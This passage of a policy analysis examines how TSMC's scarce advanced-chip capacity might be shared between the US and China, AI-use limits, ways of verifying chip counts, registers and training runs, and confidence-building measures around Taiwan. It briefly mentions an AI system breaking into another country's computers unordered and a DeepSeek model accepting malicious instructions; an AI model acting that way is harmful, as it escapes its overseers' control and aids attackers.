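Collins and Erickson are more convincing about the first months, because a complete cut-off would immediately deprive the supplier countries of chips. Cheng's prediction is more plausible for new machines, which those countries could withhold with less harm to themselves. Collins and Erickson also suggest a "golden share", a special share that would let Taiwan's government veto a takeover of the company. A shared-access arrangement would need some such protection, since otherwise China could accept its quota and later buy the company.

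Stockpiling a year's supply of spare parts in Taiwan would protect both powers' chip supply if the Dutch or American government later decided to stop exporting parts, but it would also help an occupier keep the fabs running.

### How scarce the capacity is

*TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in June 2026 that demand had exceeded what the company could supply. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, an analyst asked Wei whether demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips exceeded supply by more than the 30% to 50% that investors assumed. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". He added that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

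The shortage continued into the autumn. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple were taking most of the advanced production and packaging. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts CoWoS packaging capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with a plan to reach 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026) reports in *AI hands foundries pricing power* that high-bandwidth memory is also likely to stay in short supply for a long time.

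TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. It still expects supply to be tighter that year than in 2026, according to 박's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026), a Korean report on the October earnings call. A new fab takes two or three years to build, so most of what TSMC spends now will add little capacity before 2028.

### How TSMC chooses among its customers

A company with this much unmet demand could raise prices until enough buyers gave up. Wei has ruled out suddenly raising them four- or fivefold, which customers could not survive. Taiwanese chip designers have instead been told that foundry prices will rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). TSMC is also considering a 20% increase for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. These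 increases are too small to bring demand down to supply, so TSMC has to decide which customers will not get the capacity they want.

TSMC starts from its customers' product plans, which it discusses with them years ahead. It doesn't publish its contracts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much customers commit to in advance. But Wei says it takes about five years to go from choosing a foundry's technology to producing in volume, which ties a customer to TSMC even without a long contract.

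TSMC also checks whether customers can use what they order. It has sent teams to American data centres to look at construction and power supplies. TechSpot, relying on a Chinese technology site that cites unnamed industry sources, reports that TSMC now gives each customer a credit limit and wants cash for any part of an order above it.

A Chinese AI company would be at a disadvantage in this queue. It would have no recent history of AI orders at TSMC, and Beijing would have to let TSMC's inspectors into Chinese data centres. The American rule that protects US customers' foundry capacity would also count against it.

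A small quota would still be easy to fit in. If one packaging wafer holds about 30 processors the size of the H200, a Chinese quota of 50,000 processors a month would take about 1,700 wafers, or 1.3% of the 130,000 TSMC expects to package. Sharing becomes much harder if Chinese companies want large volumes of chips made to their own designs.

### Three ways to divide 100,000 wafers

Suppose the fabs can make 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and American companies ask for 100,000, Chinese companies for 30,000 and everyone else for 10,000. These numbers are invented, but the 40% by which requests exceed capacity is within the range investors assumed in July.

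| Buyers | Request | In proportion to requests | Fixed shares of 80, 10 and 10% | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 100,000 | 71,400 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Chinese | 30,000 | 21,400 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Others | 10,000 | 7,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The fixed shares give American companies about 8,600 more wafers than proportional sharing would, and the others 2,900 more, all taken from China's allocation. Washington would therefore prefer the fixed shares, and Beijing the proportional rule.

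The proportional rule is easy to cheat. If Chinese companies request 47,100 wafers when they need 30,000, they get the full 30,000, and the American companies' allocation drops to about 63,600. If everyone then exaggerates to the same degree, the shares return to where they started, but TSMC receives requests for 220,000 wafers when real demand is 140,000. If it built fabs to meet those requests, it would have far too many.

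Wei has described this problem at TSMC. He believes each customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Requiring prepayment makes exaggeration more expensive, but it is a weaker deterrent if TSMC refunds customers for wafers it can't deliver.

Under the common ceiling, every group gets what it asks for up to the same limit, here 60,000 wafers. Economists call this the uniform rule and like it because buyers who want only what they need can't gain by lying about their needs. But buyers can stockpile chips, so they may want more than they need. If Chinese companies asked for 50,000 wafers, they and the Americans would get 45,000 each.

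The ceiling also depends on who counts as one buyer. If ten American companies each asked for 10,000 wafers and the rule counted them separately but China as one buyer, the ceiling would fall to about 8,300 wafers per buyer. China would get 8,300 wafers and the American companies 83,300 in total, so Beijing and Washington would argue about how to count buyers as much as about the rule itself.

Fixed shares remove the reason to exaggerate demand each month, although both governments would still exaggerate it when they renegotiated the shares. Fixed shares can also waste capacity. If American demand fell to 70,000 wafers, 10,000 wafers of the American share would go unused because Chinese companies couldn't buy them. The agreement would need to let TSMC sell unused wafers to other buyers.

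Giving China part of any new capacity might be the least painful way to begin. Suppose American companies now receive 90,000 wafers and others 10,000. If capacity grew to 120,000, TSMC could give Chinese buyers 10,000 of the new wafers and still meet the American companies' original request in full. The American companies would probably want more by then, but they would not have to give up wafers they already had.

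Whichever rule they chose, the governments would have to define which chips count toward China's share. Many of TSMC's chips reach China through foreign designers such as Qualcomm, MediaTek and Nvidia. A 10% share that included all these chips might leave little for AI. It would be simpler to count only AI processors and assign each one to the country of its final user. The share would also have to include packaging and memory.

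### Who would decide

TSMC is the best informed candidate because it knows which designs are ready, how many chips each wafer yields and which customers can pay. But companies based in North America provide three-quarters of its revenue, and in a shortage it has little commercial reason to favour a Chinese newcomer. Beijing would also expect it to give way to American pressure, though TSMC may be getting better able to resist. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources as saying that the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

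A joint board of American, Chinese and Taiwanese officials could protect China's share from such pressure, but it would be a poor way to run a fab. If every member had a veto, an unrelated dispute could hold up orders. If decisions went by majority, Beijing would expect to be outvoted.

A treaty body could set shares for several years and settle complaints, but it would be too slow to choose among individual customers, whose needs change quickly. For example, Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

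It would make more sense for the treaty to set each country's share for two or three years, for TSMC to choose the customers within each share, and for an independent auditor to check the totals. Governments would still argue over the shares, but they would stay out of the weekly production schedule.

### What sharing would do to TSMC

American investors held 41% of TSMC's Taipei-listed shares and 68% of its New York-listed receipts in 2023, according to Collins and Erickson. Its largest single shareholder is a Taiwanese government fund. A small quota for Chinese buyers would cost these owners little. If TSMC sold those buyers 10,000 wafers a month at $2,000 less per wafer than other customers would pay, it would lose $240 million a year, compared with expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion.

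TSMC would gain little from Chinese orders while the shortage lasted, because each wafer for a Chinese customer would replace one it could have sold elsewhere. Those orders would be more valuable if the AI boom faded. The greater risks for TSMC's owners are that governments would set prices too low, which would discourage new fabs, or would tell TSMC to reserve capacity for Chinese orders and later ban those orders. The arrangement could require buyers or their governments to pay for reserved capacity they didn't use.

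Chinese engineers would need confidential details of TSMC's manufacturing process to design chips for it. TSMC already shares such details for Chinese phone chips, and it keeps information from competing customers such as Nvidia and AMD separate. A joint board would be a bigger threat to TSMC's secrets if its members could see order books and yields, because a rival could use them to work out a customer's costs and launch plans. To prevent this, an auditor could report only national totals.

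Under a national quota, TSMC could still keep its promise not to compete with its customers, because it wouldn't have to sell its own chips. It has never promised to treat all customers alike, and it already favours those with money and data centres. But a quota would make nationality a formal reason to turn down an order. American companies that lost wafers to Huawei might then move more of their business to Samsung or Intel, though only slowly.

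TSMC might accept a quota more readily than outside control of its factories. According to 张, TSMC was discussing in October whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, and Wei said different kinds of partnership were possible but TSMC would have to run the fab.

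## Agreements on AI use and how they could be checked

Proposals to sell China advanced chips usually include limits on how it may use them, because otherwise the United States would be supplying a military rival.

Beijing would also want limits on American AI, since a deal that restricted only the Chinese buyer would do little to ease its fears about the American lead.

### Four possible limits

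Human control of nuclear weapons is the easiest limit to agree on. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, calls this a signed agreement, but each government only stated it in its own account of the meeting. Neither government will let the other examine its nuclear command system, so nobody can check the promise. The promise also does not rule out AI that interprets radar warnings and advises the person who decides. It does little to make chip sales safer, because an automatic launch system could run on old processors.

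A ban on sales to military buyers would require more of China. The United States already includes such a ban in its H200 licences. In *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, Triolo and Qian suggest civilian-use assurances for critical minerals and licences for trusted companies. A bargain could combine the two restrictions, with China promising that its military wouldn't use Taiwanese processors and the United States promising that its missiles wouldn't contain Chinese rare earths. Each side would then risk losing its supply if it cheated, but the United States would find it hard to make that promise while American weapons makers still need those minerals.

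China's military could benefit even if China fully complied with the ban on military use of Taiwanese chips. If Chinese internet companies switched to imported chips, more Huawei chips would be available for military use. A civilian company could also train a model on permitted chips and give the military a copy to run on Huawei chips. To close these gaps, the ban would also have to cover Chinese chips and AI models.

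Joint limits on dangerous capabilities might, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A terrorist could use an American or a Chinese model, so both governments have something to gain from such limits. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay republished by QOSHE, cites American government research in which a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. China has begun testing for such risks too. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, examined 18 models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

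Many dangerous capabilities are useful to armies and spies. Werbach doubts that the United States or China would give up capabilities such as attacking through software flaws that nobody else has found or disrupting an enemy's AI. The two governments could agree to limit only what companies release to the public. That would help against terrorists, but it wouldn't reassure an American general worried about selling chips to China.

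Caps on computing power for training are the hardest of the four to negotiate. Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One possible cap is 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report runs above that level, until Trump revoked the order. If they ran at 40% of their rated speed, 50,000 H200s (one month of the quota imagined earlier) could complete a run of that size in about 58 days. China would soon own enough chips to break the cap, so only inspections could enforce it.

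A fixed cap also weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a training run just under the cap could after two years match the performance of a run that used eight times as much computing at the start. The United States would give up more than China under a common cap, because American companies have far more computing power.

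### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the essay on QOSHE, the talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who cared more about foreign policy and chip controls.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their May summit in Beijing, they set up a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They set up a formal dialogue on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, and that the two countries would open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same plans but referred to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.

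The channel could matter if an AI system in one country broke into computers in the other without anyone ordering it to. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government could mistake such a malfunction for a deliberate attack. But two months after the announcement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

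Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the US and China would also share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The *Foreign Affairs* essay similarly recommends that the two countries discuss how to organise safety tests without revealing the exact tactics that make a model misbehave, since a rival could use those.

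When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent described a more specific pledge, first as human involvement in "any military decisions" and then as a bar on AI acting alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing its own target. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

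China would get no chips in return for AI limits under any of these agreements, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A shared-access arrangement would require negotiating AI limits and chip controls together, as the Chinese diplomats in Geneva apparently wanted.

Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic while the US and China trust each other so little, and prefers small steps such as practising together for AI accidents and agreeing on terminology. Triolo and Qian instead want a permanent US-China Board of Technology Stability to deal with export controls, AI safety and supply chains, and to regularly review the technical thresholds in the controls. The same officials would then see both sides of a possible trade between chip access and limits on AI, but Triolo and Qian don't specify which chips China would get for accepting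 which limits.

### Counting chips at the fab

Inspectors checking a chip agreement could start with TSMC's production records. They would compare the number of wafers that entered production, the number of working dies (individual chips) cut from them, and the number of finished processors that left. The yield, or share of dies that work, is the easiest figure to falsify, because it varies from week to week and outsiders normally have only the fab's own test results.

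Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 70% of the dies work. That gives 42,000 good dies, enough for 21,000 processors if each uses two dies, as Nvidia's B200 does. If the fab declares a yield of 69%, it can hide 600 good dies, enough for 300 processors. The right-hand column shows the effect of the same understatement over a year at a fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month.

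| | 1,000 wafers | 240,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies at 70% | 42,000 | 10,080,000 |
| Good dies declared at 69% | 41,400 | 9,936,000 |
| Hidden dies | 600 | 144,000 |
| Hidden processors | 300 | 72,000 |
| Memory stacks needed to finish them | 2,400 | 576,000 |

If defects were spread at random, an inspector would have to test about 19,000 dies, or 315 wafers, to distinguish a 70% yield from 69% with confidence. Real defects cluster, so the sample would have to be larger. That is a heavy burden for a batch of 1,000 wafers, but 315 wafers are less than 2% of the larger fab's monthly output. Inspectors at large nuclear fuel reprocessing plants face a similar problem, since a 1% measurement error can conceal enough plutonium for several bombs.

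Memory purchases could also be checked (see the last row of the table). A B200 needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so anyone who hid dies at TSMC would also have to buy memory secretly from the few suppliers, or find Chinese memory that fitted the design.

TSMC needs detailed production records to run its fabs, but no international body inspects them. Even accurate records can fail to identify the real customer. TSMC could have correctly counted every die it unknowingly made for Huawei. Inspectors would also have to find out who owned each design and where the finished processors went. Inspections at TSMC would not show what SMIC was making.

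### Following the chips after they leave

A register would list every AI processor by serial number, with its owner and address, and the owner would have to report each sale or move. Inspectors could then detect missing processors by checking a random sample. If China had registered 50,000 processors and 500 had disappeared, an inspector who tried to find 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. If only 50 had disappeared, the inspector would have to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance.

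The register would miss any processor that was never entered in it, such as the 300 hidden at the fab. It would also not show who was renting time on a processor that was at its registered location. No international register of AI chips exists. Exporters have records of their own sales, but a server can change owners several times afterwards.

Proof of location would make the register harder to falsify. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can't make a distant chip look closer by relaying the signal, because relaying adds delay. But the test fails if someone extracts the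 key, and a slow network can make an honest owner's chip look too far away to pass.

This method suits the current controls, under which a banned chip should not be in China at all. Under shared access, many chips would be in China legally, and checks would have to establish which building they were in. A circle hundreds of kilometres wide could contain both an Alibaba data centre and a nearby army base. Servers closer to the chips would narrow the circle, but Beijing would have to allow them, and inspectors would still have to visit.

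Beijing is already suspicious of chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for exported chips to carry tracking features.

The technology for tracking chips partly exists. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it.

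Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence package. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The bill would require exporters to have a way to detect diversion of their chips, which could be location signals, company attestations or inspections. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

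Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text asks only for "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the practical point is sound. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move its chips out, or borrow others to replace any that are missing. The sampling figures above also assume that the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will ask to see.

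The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. That evening AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that all three chip bills were in the package and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Senate had separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May, which would create a Commerce Department programme to reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Informers could reveal what a location signal can't, such as a manager renting registered chips to the army.

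Lawmakers wrote the Chip Security Act to keep chips out of China, but the bill's checks could also make it safer to sell them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the United States could export more chips if it could see where they went. Foster wants to go further in 2027, with a bill requiring advanced processors to have a valid licence before they could connect. The United States could then enforce limits on use powerfully, by switching off chips that China had already bought, but China could hardly treat such a supply as secure.

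### Inspecting data centres and training runs

Large data centres are difficult to hide. With cooling, 100,000 H200s would draw roughly 150 megawatts, and satellites could photograph the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. Inspectors on site could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and check for connections to military networks. They would miss unknown sites too small to show up in satellite images or electricity records. They also couldn't tell from the hardware alone what it was computing.

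American officials already visit some buyers in China to check whether they are using controlled goods as promised, but these visits require the Chinese commerce ministry's permission. No arrangement lets Chinese officials inspect American data centres, and Beijing would probably demand one in exchange for allowing unannounced visits to Chinese data centres.

In Europe, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a way to check such reports in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector picks a few intervals and repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each one. If the result matches the next copy, the developer probably did what it reported. Inspectors would also have to compare the reported computing with the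 number of chips on the site, because a developer could report one run honestly and do another in secret.

Developers would strongly object to this, because the saved copies and training data are their most valuable secrets. According to the essay on QOSHE, methods that need access to a model's inner workings should stay off limits in US-China talks. That would rule out Shavit's test in its simple form. A sealed computer that both governments had examined might run the test and report only whether the results matched. But each government would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with it, and nobody has yet used such a machine to check an agreement between rival states.

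### A draft treaty with a different aim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that fears superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty that combines many of these checks. The treaty is meant to halt dangerous AI development and would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Its article on chip production contains much of what a plan for sharing chips would need, although the treaty itself is not such a plan.

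Under the article, inspectors would follow AI chips from the production of memory and logic dies through packaging, testing and server assembly, and would track extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. MIRI thinks this is feasible because so few companies are involved, and probably only two or three plants make the 5-nanometre chips that most AI processors have used. The newest processors are made at 3 nanometres, so inspectors would need to cover more plants. They could exclude phone chips, because AI processors are recognisable by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI.

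Countries that joined the treaty could buy AI chips from one another, and regulators would normally approve the sales. Countries outside it would get neither the chips nor the machines to make them, so access would be a reward for accepting inspection. Regulators would be stricter about sales of machines, even to members, because a country could join, build up its own fabs and then leave. Thompson and Copeland also distinguished between selling chips and selling the machines to make them, but their aim was to keep China dependent on Taiwan.

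Unlike chip sales alone, the draft would give China less reason to fear falling hopelessly behind, because American laboratories would also have to stop at the cap. In the earlier worked example, this would lower D, the value to Beijing of denying the chips to the United States. But American companies would have to end their most ambitious work. Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed "strong regulations" meant to suppress superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance.

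If inspectors couldn't prevent smuggling, MIRI's fallback is to ban the production of new AI chips. That might still serve a treaty meant to stop AI development, but a commons would have no new AI chips to share.

### How much cheating an agreement could tolerate

The main objection to all these limits is that armed forces can do a lot with few chips, and their work often looks civilian. A model that finds wheat fields in satellite photographs needs only modest changes to find tanks. A room with 300 B200 chips would draw about 600 kilowatts and fit inside an ordinary office building or university. An inspector who found it might see nothing suspicious.

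Supporters can reply that an agreement only has to catch breaches large enough to matter. This is a good answer for a training cap if the cap is high. At 40% of their rated speed, the 300 processors hidden in the wafer example would need almost 12 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. They would reach MIRI's lower cap of 10^24 in about six weeks, so a treaty with that cap would need far more accurate counting at the fab.

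The 72,000 processors from the larger fab could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 18 days. To get them, a cheat would have to falsify a whole fab's reported yield for a year, obtain more than half a million memory stacks and hide a data centre of nearly 150 megawatts. The cheat probably couldn't keep all three secret, though any one of them might escape notice.

The reply works less well for a ban on military buyers, because a weapons programme might need only a few hundred processors. The best defence of the ban is that China's forces can already get that many from Huawei or smugglers, so legal sales would add little at that scale. Smugglers would find it much harder to deliver 100,000 of the best processors to one site. Inspectors would have a fair chance of detecting military use on that scale, but not of detecting that a civilian company had trained a model legally and then copied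 it for the army.

A training cap would restrict a model before anyone could copy it, which is a reason to prefer a cap despite the political difficulty. Inspectors would also have more physical evidence for checking a cap than for checking a promise about who uses a chip. But the cap would have to cover training runs on Huawei's processors as well as Nvidia's, so inspectors would need to visit both SMIC's and TSMC's fabs, and data centres in both China and the United States.

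## Confidence-building measures among Washington, Beijing and Taipei

Confidence-building measures commit governments to behave in ways that would expose an attack or a broken promise while the other side still had time to respond. Inspectors could tell Washington where China's chips were, but they could not warn it of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where the chips are made.

European governments, the United States and Canada developed confidence-building measures during the Cold War. Under an agreement they reached in Stockholm in 1986, each had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops. A government that wanted to disguise an invasion as an exercise had to announce the exercise in advance or visibly break the rule. In February 2022 Ukraine used a successor agreement to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering on Ukraine's border. Russia's failure to reply was another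 warning sign, but the agreement did not prevent the invasion.

Advance notice of military exercises can help Taiwan judge whether an exercise is cover for an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one large Chinese exercise in 100 is. If China never announces its exercises, Taiwan learns nothing from the lack of an announcement, and the chance of an attack stays at 1%. Now suppose China promises to announce them all, and does so for 95% of its genuine exercises but only half of those that hide an attack, because notice would let Taiwan prepare. An unannounced exercise would then have a 9% chance of being an attack, and an announced one about 0.5%. If China announced both kinds equally often, Taiwan would learn nothing from the announcements and would need more detail, such as which units were taking part and whether the landing ships were carrying ammunition.

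### The position in 2026

Beijing uses exercises around Taiwan to punish as well as to train. In December 2025, its forces practised blockading Taiwanese ports less than two weeks after Washington approved about $11 billion in arms for the island. They announced the exercise only on the morning it began. Chinese aircraft and ships patrol around Taiwan every day, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

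Another American arms package, worth about $14 billion, has stalled. Congress informally cleared it in January 2026, but the White House never sent the formal notification that would let the sale proceed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. The administration says it needs the munitions for the war with Iran. Trump has also called the arms a "very good negotiating chip" with Beijing.

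The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008. In 2014 they agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and a voluntary scheme for telling each other about major military activities. Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) point out in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, a RAND study, that such channels often don't work and that Beijing tends to cut them in a crisis. Beijing cancelled several after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and its defence minister refused a call when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon the following February. Contact resumed late in 2023. A year later another Chinese defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

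Beijing and Taipei have even less contact. From 2008 to 2016 they negotiated through two nominally private bodies, which signed more than 20 agreements on matters such as flights and trade. The officials in charge of cross-strait policy set up a hotline at the end of 2015. Beijing halted official contact in 2016 because Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's new president, would not endorse its position that both sides belong to one China. The two sides still have some practical contact, for example over rescues at sea.

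### What the Trump-Xi meetings changed

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi warned Trump that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington mishandled Taiwan. He also asked both sides to use their military channels more, according to NTD's *Trump Invites China's Xi to September White House Meeting, Following Beijing Summit*. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, attended the summit, which Asia Times took as a sign that Washington wanted a military line to Beijing.

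After his summit with Xi, Trump said the two had discussed the arms package "in great detail" and that he had "made no commitment either way" on Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan a Decent Peace at the Trump-Xi Summit*. A week later, Taiwan's government said Washington had not told it of any delay to arms sales (Blanchard and Lee's *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*, 2026), so Taipei was relying on Trump's remarks to reporters for news about its own weapons.

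Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries improved. Around the start of September, the American commander in the Pacific met the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, which would fight any war over Taiwan. It was their first meeting in person, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists no limit on exercises around Taiwan.

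A joint U.S.-China working group on crises met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said the talks covered how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.*, 2026). Neither side mentioned the memorandum in its account.

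Washington and Beijing moved less on Taiwan itself. In September Xi urged Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, which is stronger than the usual American position of not supporting it. Trump did not adopt the word. In Shenzhen two months later he repeated that the United States "does not support" independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

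The arms package remained on hold. Analysts had suggested in September that Washington might wait because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026). The German Marshall Fund warns that Beijing takes the delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of arms sales, and that the longer the delay lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Washington goes ahead with the sale. China has made no matching promise about its exercises, so the United States seems to be getting very little in return.

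### RAND's withdrawn study

Mazarr and colleagues paired an American scholar with a Chinese one on each of three disputes, including Taiwan. Rorry Daniels of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Jie Dalei of Peking University each described their own government's position on the island and their understanding of the other's. No Taiwanese scholar had a similar role. The RAND team also collected earlier American and Chinese proposals, then brought the scholars together at a workshop in May 2025. The approach is a sensible way to find ideas that both sides might discuss, though it can't show whether those ideas would work.

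The workshop found that Washington takes the status quo to mean staying put, while Beijing takes it to mean moving towards unification. Mazarr and colleagues therefore aim to keep Beijing content with moving slowly. They would keep war as risky as possible for China, combine that threat with political reassurance and regular talks between senior officials, and set up unofficial talks with links to both countries' leaders. Their boldest suggestion is that Washington use its influence to stop Taiwan's leaders from provoking Beijing.

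In their chapter on technology, they propose that each power warn that direct interference with laboratories, data centres or chip plants in its homeland would bring an immediate and proportional response. They don't say whether this would cover Taiwan's fabs. Beijing considers Taiwan part of its homeland, so extending the warnings to the island would reopen the dispute over sovereignty.

Mazarr and colleagues see China's habit of linking issues as an obstacle. The Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear arms while fighting proxy wars in Africa, but Beijing cancels climate talks over Taiwan and has asked for relief from export controls in return for deeper talks on AI safety. This habit partly helps a chip bargain, which requires Beijing to accept chips in exchange for military restraint. But it also means a dispute over any other issue could end the deal.

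RAND promoted the study in its newsletter on 16 October 2025 but, according to The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy*, withdrew it within a couple of days. RAND's only explanation on the study's page is that it "has been withdrawn for further review". The recommendations are still worth considering, but RAND no longer stands behind them. Some American politicians reject the whole approach. Mazarr and colleagues quote Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, who thinks that seeking dialogue instead of containment "feeds Xi Jinping's appetite for conquest".

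### Five measures and what they would cost

All three militaries could give advance notice of exercises. Taiwan already announces its main annual exercise, and China warns shipping before it fires live ammunition, though sometimes only shortly before. Radar and satellites would reveal any large unannounced exercise. Beijing would lose the most, because it can't give weeks' notice of a drill meant to punish an unexpected visit or speech. Taipei would fear being lulled by an announced exercise that turned into an attack. Mazarr and colleagues suggest that Washington also tell Beijing about upcoming arms sales, which would give Beijing time to object before a sale became public.

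Either side can easily check that a hotline works by placing a test call, but Washington fears that Beijing will stop answering in a crisis. According to Mazarr and colleagues, China's armed forces appear to see crisis management as a threat to their ability to use crises for strategic effect. An opponent who can't get through may be more frightened and back down. A hotline about the fabs would also need to include someone in Taiwan, because if the power failed in Tainan, the grid operator and TSMC would be the first to know whether the cause was a cyberattack, an earthquake or a broken transformer.

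Limits on deployments near Taiwan are easier to check than to make fair, because if the American and Chinese navies both withdrew, China's could return first. At 20 knots, a ship can cross the 180 kilometres of the Taiwan Strait in about five hours, but the trip to Taiwan takes about three days from Guam and nine from Hawaii. A limit on the number of landing ships that China gathers and loads near the strait would make more sense, because an invasion would need a great many of them. In return, China would want limits on American missiles in Japan and the Philippines, whose governments would have to agree.

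A more modest limit would be the median line down the Taiwan Strait. For decades Chinese and Taiwanese military aircraft mostly kept to their own sides of the line, although Beijing never formally accepted it. Chinese aircraft have crossed it regularly since August 2022. Beijing could observe the line again without signing anything, and Taiwan's radar would show whether it did.

Sea access matters because Taiwan stores so little natural gas. If Chinese patrols halved deliveries by stopping tankers for inspection, an 11-day reserve would last about 22 days. A promise not to blockade the island would therefore have to cover inspections, including those by China's coast guard, which Beijing could present as ordinary policing. Any interference would quickly show up in shipping records. Beijing would give up its best means of pressure short of war, and might demand similar guarantees for its own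 oil imports. In September Trump and Xi agreed that no country may charge tolls on international waterways, but Beijing doesn't accept that the Taiwan Strait is one.

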